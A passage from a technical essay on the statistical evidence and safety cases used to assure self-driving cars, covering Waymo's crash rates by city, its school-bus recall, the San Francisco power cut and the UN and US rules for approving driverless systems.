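Both systems have about 100 crashes, but 95 successful repairs improve the second system, which has many causes, by less than 10%. The Good–Turing estimate differs between the two systems even before anyone makes a repair. In the system with few causes, each cause produces about ten crashes, and probably none produces just one. In the system with many causes, about 90 produce one crash each, which gives an estimate of 0.9 crashes per million miles from causes not yet seen.

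Developers reply that a fleet learns faster than any human driver, because every car benefits from what one car encounters. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet should encounter a one-in-a-billion-mile event about once every five years. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet five times as large, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That fleet would encounter such an event about once a year. Developers can also learn from near misses and simulate variations on each one, so they don't have to wait for a crash.

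With a bigger fleet, a developer finds causes sooner but also has more crashes while finding them. A stronger reply to Koopman's argument is that a learned component may generalise. If training on one oddly towed pickup also corrects the forecasts for trailers and broken-down buses, one repair removes several causes, and the 1,000 causes in the table might need only about 50 repairs. The more causes each repair removes, the weaker Koopman's argument becomes. A developer could check whether repairs generalise in its own system by tracking first-time failures per million miles from one release to the next. If they do, that rate should fall faster than it would from fixing only the causes already seen.

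### New cities and new weather

A new city can change how often the car meets familiar conditions, and developers can allow for this by reweighting their test results. Reweighting cannot account for conditions they have never sampled. For example, a detector trained mostly on small European cars may draw its boxes too small where pickups are common, and reweighting the European results would not show how large the error is.

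Weather can severely affect a self-driving car. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the uncorrected car failed in every scenario with fog or rain. Its perception networks were much simpler than those in a commercial robotaxi, so the size of the effect may differ in a robotaxi.

Waymo's results by city test a complete system more directly. The table shows crash counts calculated from the mileage and rates Waymo published for the period through June 2026. Austin and Atlanta are the newest areas.

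| Area | Rider-only miles | Injury crashes, Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 52 | 180 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 55 | 553 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 58 | 167 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 11 | 68 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 7 | 56 | 0.81 |

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) emphasises how consistent the company's performance has been as it expanded. The figures support this for injury crashes. Austin and Atlanta together had 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.68 in the three older areas. Allowing for chance, the true rate in the new cities could be up to about 40% higher than in the old ones, but that would still be far below the human benchmark.

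Waymo's own crash rates are more informative than its percentage reductions for comparing cities. Waymo reports a larger reduction in injury crashes in Atlanta (87%) than in Phoenix (71%), although its cars had more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta. The reduction is larger because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix.

Waymo has driven too few miles in its new cities to show whether it reduces serious injuries there. It reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crashes and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. By the rule of three, a count of zero is consistent with an average of up to 3, so Waymo's true rate there could be more than 50% higher than the human rate. Waymo also chose these cities and prepared for them before it removed the drivers, so the results show only that its system can move to the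 kind of city Waymo selects.

Austin has the lowest injury crash rate of the five areas, but Waymo's cars also had their most publicised trouble with school buses there.

### A new release with an old record

Because retraining can change any of a network's behaviour, the old crash record describes software that no longer drives the car, and a new release takes a long time to build up a record of its own. Suppose Waymo's fleet drives one release for six weeks at 4 million miles a week without a serious-injury crash. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate is

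3 / 24 million = 0.125 per million miles

Waymo's overall record is three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.011 per million miles. The new release could have a rate eleven times the average of its predecessors, which would be about 60% of the human rate of 0.21, and still have a 5% chance of completing six weeks without a serious crash. Showing from its own miles that it was no worse than that average would take another 62 weeks with no serious crash.

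Less severe crashes give an earlier warning. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet should have about 16 in six weeks. If Waymo treated 24 or more as an alarm, chance alone would trigger it in about one six-week period in 25. The alarm would detect a doubling of the crash rate about nine times in ten, but a 50% increase only about half the time.

Conservative Bayesian methods offer a way to combine a new release's short record with earlier evidence. Assessors state how confident they are, before the release has driven, that its crash rate is at most some low value ε. Call this confidence θ. They do not have to say anything else about what the rate might be. The method fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible, by assuming that the rate is exactly ε if they are right and only just above the acceptable limit p if they are wrong. After n miles without a crash, their confidence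 that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

This formula gives the 69 million death-free miles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* when p is RAND's human death rate, ε is a hundredth of p, θ is 90% and the required confidence is 95%.

For a new release, θ has to be based partly on evidence from the previous one. If Waymo's whole record is treated as belonging to the previous release, which is a generous assumption, it gives 95% confidence that the old rate was at most 0.029 per million. If assessors are also 95% confident that the new release is no worse, both judgements hold with at least 90% confidence, so θ is 90%.

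The table shows the effect of different degrees of confidence in the new release, with p set at 0.05 per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate.

| Confidence that the new release is no worse | θ before driving | Confidence after six clean weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 75% | 83% |
| 55% | 50% | 63% |

Six clean weeks add only a few percentage points of confidence in the upper rows. Almost all the confidence there comes from the belief that the release is no worse, which rests on simulation, regression tests (repeats of tests that earlier versions passed) and engineering judgement. The method makes its dependence on this belief explicit but does not justify it. The method also assumes that the release will keep driving in similar conditions, and it treats safety as one overall rate, although a release could be better overall and still contain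 a new fault in one kind of situation.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's system already had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo, a software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a problem when it changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. The system then classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as obstructing it, so they drove on while the bus's lights were flashing.

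The old feature and the new prediction method may each have been sound on their own. A prediction benchmark would not have tested the feature, and the earlier road evidence for the feature came from cars with a different predictor. To catch the fault, testers would have had to run the new release through encounters with stopped buses and wait long enough to see whether the car stayed still.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and dates the first known event to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In its opening notice, NHTSA said earlier incidents were likely, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. Waymo's engineers traced the fault that month, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. On 10 December it filed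 a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

The violations continued, with Austin school officials citing at least three after 17 November (Washington Times, 2025). By mid-January, the district had counted 24 in all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Cameras on the buses recorded them, as Education Week explains, so districts without such cameras may undercount violations, making comparisons between cities unfair.

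One later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

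The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for a bus, but it could not correct a wrong answer from remote staff. Their training and the images they receive can also change between releases.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix failed. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). That is nearly three quarters of the company's vehicles, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents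 It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's notice. The notice marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

If most of the incidents happened after the fix, the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. Judging by Waymo's published totals, its cars drove roughly 25 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 190 million more by the time the query opened. Leaving out school holidays, they covered perhaps five times as many miles after the fix as before it. If there were 20 incidents before the fix, about 100 would have followed at the same rate per mile. A fix that prevented three quarters of those would still leave 25, a majority of the 45 in total.

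The timing of the later incidents matters just as much. If nearly all of them happened before April 2026, the cars had by then driven only about twice as many miles since the fix as before it. In that case, if most of the violations came after the fix, it cut violations per mile by less than about half. Outsiders cannot tell which description is closer without the dates and the total.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March. It had 12 related citations in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025. At that pace, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school since March. Receiving none would be good evidence of improvement if cameras and police were as active as before and the cars still met as many buses. But several districts had asked Waymo to keep away at pickup and drop-off times, so the cars may have met fewer.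 Waymo also worked with the Austin district to collect data on the buses' light patterns in various conditions, as it told FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Even if the problem is now solved, it took more than one software change, and only the record since the latest change could prove it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the system mostly worked at individual junctions.

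The problem arose because all the cars shared the same remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If the cars send nine, each gets an answer quickly, but if they send twelve, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting and a new one takes twelve minutes to reach an agent. A fleet half the size would send six requests a minute in the same power cut and have no backlog. Waymo introduced the confirmation step during its early deployment and says it was effective in smaller outages, but that result did not hold for a larger fleet in a larger outage.

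Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to run well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some were due to congestion or other causes. The car continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest.

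*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation that had caused the power cut had to move another stopped Waymo car before more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. None of this would appear in a record of crashes and injuries, because any harm the cars caused came from standing still.

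Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That distinction matters less for assurance than it seems to, because each trip counts as a separate trial in evidence from individual cars, while in a citywide emergency hundreds of cars need help at once and some block others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that clearing such a jam may be difficult if the operator treats every car as independent. There had been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during a previous activation of the city's emergency centre without getting an effective response.

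Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager told a hearing in March 2026 that cars with this information need not contact remote staff at dark signals. This removes the queue for remote staff, but it also removes a human check at the junctions where the system was sometimes unsure. Waymo can defend this change with the thousands of dark signals its cars crossed that day, if it can show how many they crossed without help.

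The change deals with a power cut in which the cars can still receive messages. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman said regulators should now require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut communications as well as power. The cars would then receive neither the blackout notice nor answers from remote staff, and rubble in the streets could make their maps wrong.

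## How safety cases and regulators combine the evidence

The San Francisco power cut showed that evidence about individual cars can be sound without proving that the whole service is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how detector scores, simulations, track tests and road records together support the claim that the service is safe. Regulators increasingly ask developers to submit safety cases.

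### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case divides a claim about the whole vehicle into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, adds side claims and defeaters. A side claim explains why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, such as a gap in a test set. The developer has to refute each defeater with evidence or record it as a remaining risk.

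*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the five kinds of step the method allows. A developer can make an abstract claim concrete, replace a claim with an equivalent one, split it into smaller claims, calculate it from other quantities, or support it with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for confidence so firm that no credible new information would overturn it. That standard is very demanding for a car on public roads, where new situations keep arising. Even so, searching for defeaters makes developers look for reasons the car might be unsafe.

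### One branch for a pedestrian detector

The table outlines part of a safety case for an imaginary robotaxi with a learned pedestrian detector. Suppose the car has one dangerous encounter per 1,000 miles, in which it will hit a pedestrian unless it responds.

| Claim | Support | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians | Engineers list the ways it could injure one and set a limit for each | The list omits a hazard, such as a person trapped under the car |
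| Noticing pedestrians too late causes at most 0.1 injury crashes per million miles | 1,000 dangerous encounters per million miles × 1 in 10,000 | Dangerous encounters are more common than the developer assumed |
| The detector reports the pedestrian too late in at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous encounters | 30,000 independent test encounters without a late report | The test set has too few partly hidden pedestrians |

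For comparison, Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about 0.34 injury crashes with pedestrians per million miles.

The step from the bottom row to the middle row uses component evidence to support a claim about the car. This requires side claims that the test encounters resemble those on the road, that the definition of "too late" fits the car's real speed and brakes, and that the tracker and planner use every timely report. The last claim was false in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding the woman's tracking history. A detector test cannot establish this claim, but the developer could check it by running the complete system in closed-loop simulation with the detector's real outputs, including labels that change, and then repeating some of the runs on a track with a dummy.

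The defeater in the bottom row can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose 5% of dangerous encounters on the road involve a partly hidden pedestrian, but only 150 of the 30,000 test encounters do. By the rule of three, the detector could be late for up to 2% of hidden pedestrians. Those cases alone would then produce late reports in 1 in 1,000 dangerous encounters (0.05 × 0.02), ten times the limit. To show that they contribute no more than half the limit, the developer would need 3,000 test encounters with hidden pedestrians and no late reports. A developer who cannot collect that many could make the car drive more slowly past parked vans and recalculate which reports come too late.

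### UL 4600 and the Wayve case study

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete product. It lists topics and pitfalls that the case must address, including some specific to machine learning, but does not set a maximum crash rate.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) contrasts UL 4600 with ISO 26262. Some developers treat ISO 26262 as allowing them to write the safety argument just before release, whereas under UL 4600 they can build the product around the argument. The order affects which evidence they collect. Engineers who write the pedestrian branch of the argument early will discover that they need 3,000 encounters with hidden pedestrians, while those who write it at the end may be tempted to word the claim to fit the test set they already have. Loba and colleagues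 want developers to draft the argument at the concept stage and revise it along with the system, including after deployment.

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British developer Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end system, AV2.0. They replaced the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and added a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. They then divided the case by stage of work rather than by component, using 15 stages from gathering requirements to maintaining cars in service. For each stage, they examined the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how well the developer had checked each. A full case built this way has at least 150 parts.

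This structure makes it harder to overlook a stage of the work. However, the paper prints only three of the 15 worksheets, and they contain little evidence about driving. The worksheet on test staff lists 17 items of evidence, all of them résumés, which assessors compare with a list of required qualifications. The worksheet on methods after deployment lists 15 documents describing procedures, each backed by an audit report. Test results belong in a worksheet that the paper does not print, so readers cannot learn from these extracts how often the car brakes for pedestrians.

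The worksheet template has no column for defeaters, the main addition in Assurance 2.0. The side claim that the requirements are complete is the hardest to support, and it is the one that would have failed for Uber, whose system made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of evidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

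### Waymo's readiness criteria

In 2025 Waymo published twelve criteria for deciding whether its system is ready to deploy. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles. Waymo combines several methods because no single metric can establish safety. Together, the criteria serve four purposes, and different evidence suits each.

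| Purpose of the criteria | Evidence suited to it |
|---|---|
| Show that the system meets its stated requirements | Component and subsystem tests |
| Show that it performs well for its use and location | Simulated local scenarios, supervised driving, the record of earlier releases |
| Control known risks | Hazard analysis, track tests, simulations of dangerous scenes |
| Catch new risks | Monitoring of the fleet on the road |

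Waymo itself makes the decision. Its Safety Framework Steering Committee and Safety Board oversee the review and compare the remaining risk with targets set in advance, which makes it harder to lower the standard when a release falls short. The announcement gives no figures for these targets.

This kind of review can still miss a fault. Waymo said it was already using the criteria, so the August 2025 release that led to the school bus recall presumably passed them. The company also says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

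### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement on recognising each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, which include the United States and China.

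*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, sets out the main requirements. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for controlling risk from development through service, and submit it to regular internal and external audits. It must also present a safety case with evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads. Regulators can judge whether a test environment is suitable and ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use the findings to update its hazard analysis. Each car must also record safety data.

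Manufacturers have to understand a simulator's limits before they rely on its output. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, also lets manufacturers consider the operating environment, the car's driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules when they make claims of coverage. None of these can document coverage by itself.

The UN rules for automated vehicles leave most of the safety assurance of learned components to the manufacturer. Siddartha Khastgir, a co-author of the Wayve study, calls the rules "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). They contain no numerical performance limits, so a developer has to derive, for example, the acceptable miss rate for a pedestrian detector and defend it in the safety case.

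Governments have begun to discuss whether learned systems need more specific rules. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining requirements for end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of a crash (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). The Netherlands suggested an AI management system covering training data, model development and software changes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this would avoid both special tests for AI products and a new approval for each model update. It would save considerable work, but auditors would have to make sure that the manufacturer repeats enough tests whenever it retrains a network.

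Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 in every party that has not objected or opted out. With the Global Technical Regulation, each country instead begins its own process for adopting some or all of it, and explains in writing if it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (Vorano, 2026) reports that Canada, for example, still has to write domestic rules.

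### Approval and self-certification

Countries differ in whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence before the cars carry passengers. The European Union requires approval authorities, or technical services working for them, to assess a fully automated vehicle's driving system against set specifications. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for authorisation in advance and uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said the country had based a national rule on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions.

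American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover matters such as brakes and crash protection but not how well a self-driving system drives. A robotaxi with ordinary controls therefore needs no federal review of its safety case, although some states require permits. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving vehicles, on 25 June 2026, the day after the UN vote. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its own regulations.

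NHTSA reviews vehicles in advance when their unusual design requires an exemption from the standards. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Zoox received an exemption on 30 July for 2,500 vehicles over two years, under enhanced oversight. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency can attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them as the software develops. Adjustable conditions suit learned systems better than a single decision made before years of retraining.

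The American approach may move closer to the UN's. NHTSA has started work on performance requirements and may include a chapter on safety cases in new voluntary guidance. A transport bill that passed a House committee would require manufacturers of autonomous trucks to produce a safety case, but the Eno Center for Transportation notes that the bill omits a proposed federal framework for self-driving passenger cars. For now, federal oversight of most robotaxis relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, all of which come after the cars are on the road.

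### Bias, borrowed data and missing thresholds

People who write a safety case usually want the product to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Loba and colleagues warn that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, and that this bias has contributed to severe incidents in aviation. Defeaters offer some protection, but only if somebody with an interest in finding faults writes them, because a developer can list weak objections and refute them all.

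An independent assessor could do this better, but has to work mostly with the developer's data. Suppose the assessor rechecks 300 randomly chosen encounters from the 30,000 in the pedestrian branch and finds no scoring errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the encounters, or 300, could still have wrong scores. If all 300 were late reports, the detector's true rate of late reports would be a hundred times the limit. Under the UN rules, assessors can also run confirmatory tests they choose themselves. Fifty staged encounters without a failure would show only that the car fails in less than 6% of such encounters. These tests can expose carelessness or dishonesty in a safety case, but there are far too few of them to establish a low failure rate.

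Assessors can learn more by checking how the developer produced its data, for example by choosing the test scenes themselves or having a second team annotate them. The draft UN guidance encourages some rigour by requiring manufacturers to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if the system contributed, to show that they have dealt with the problem. But it does not require test organisations to be accredited under the usual laboratory standard, GlobalAutoRegs reports. According to a British paper from October 2026, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 also have no matching provision for assessment.

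Assessors need a standard for judging the evidence. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the UN rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply this idea, using a model of a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or another method. The choice can change the result. If one manufacturer allows its car 0.1 pedestrian injuries per million miles from late detection and another allows 0.05, the second needs twice as many test encounters. A manufacturer that describes good behaviour in selected scenes may not state a rate.

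Supporters of the UN approach can reply that a fixed number would be premature. Traffic differs between countries, nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, and a company could meet a numerical limit by testing in easy conditions. They can add that a safety case at least reveals which threshold the developer chose. Revealing the threshold answers the objection only if outsiders can read the case and compare it with others, which confidentiality may prevent.

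### Evidence that can prove the case wrong

UL 4600 links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. If the fleet crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument, the car or both.

The pedestrian branch could have such an indicator. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 4,000 dangerous encounters. At the claimed limit, it would average 1.6 late reports in four weeks. Five or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so five would be strong evidence against the claim. The fleet might collect this evidence without hurting anyone, since pedestrians sometimes step back in time. But if the detector never registers a pedestrian who steps back, the car's own records may not show the error, so the developer also needs human review of recordings or a separate detector.

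Some indicators measure dangerous situations directly. The European Commission tested several on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash in 88% of pairs, and the time left before a collision did so in 83%. These results suggest that near misses can give early warning. But they come from human drivers, and a self-driving car may crash in ways that neither measure would predict, such as by moving off with a person underneath it.

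In-service reporting lets regulators see such evidence as well. The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that operational experience will be the true test of these systems. Regulators would need reports of traffic violations as well as crashes, and the power to act on them. The European Commission has proposed explicitly linking reported events to corrective action and a review of the car's approval. It has also proposed recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, as the San Francisco power cut did.

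The first version of the UN rules also left remote assistance for later work, so it does not settle how a manufacturer should assure the advice remote staff give to cars, which was wrong in the case of the school bus in Austin. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group's final proposals for amendments are due by January 2029.
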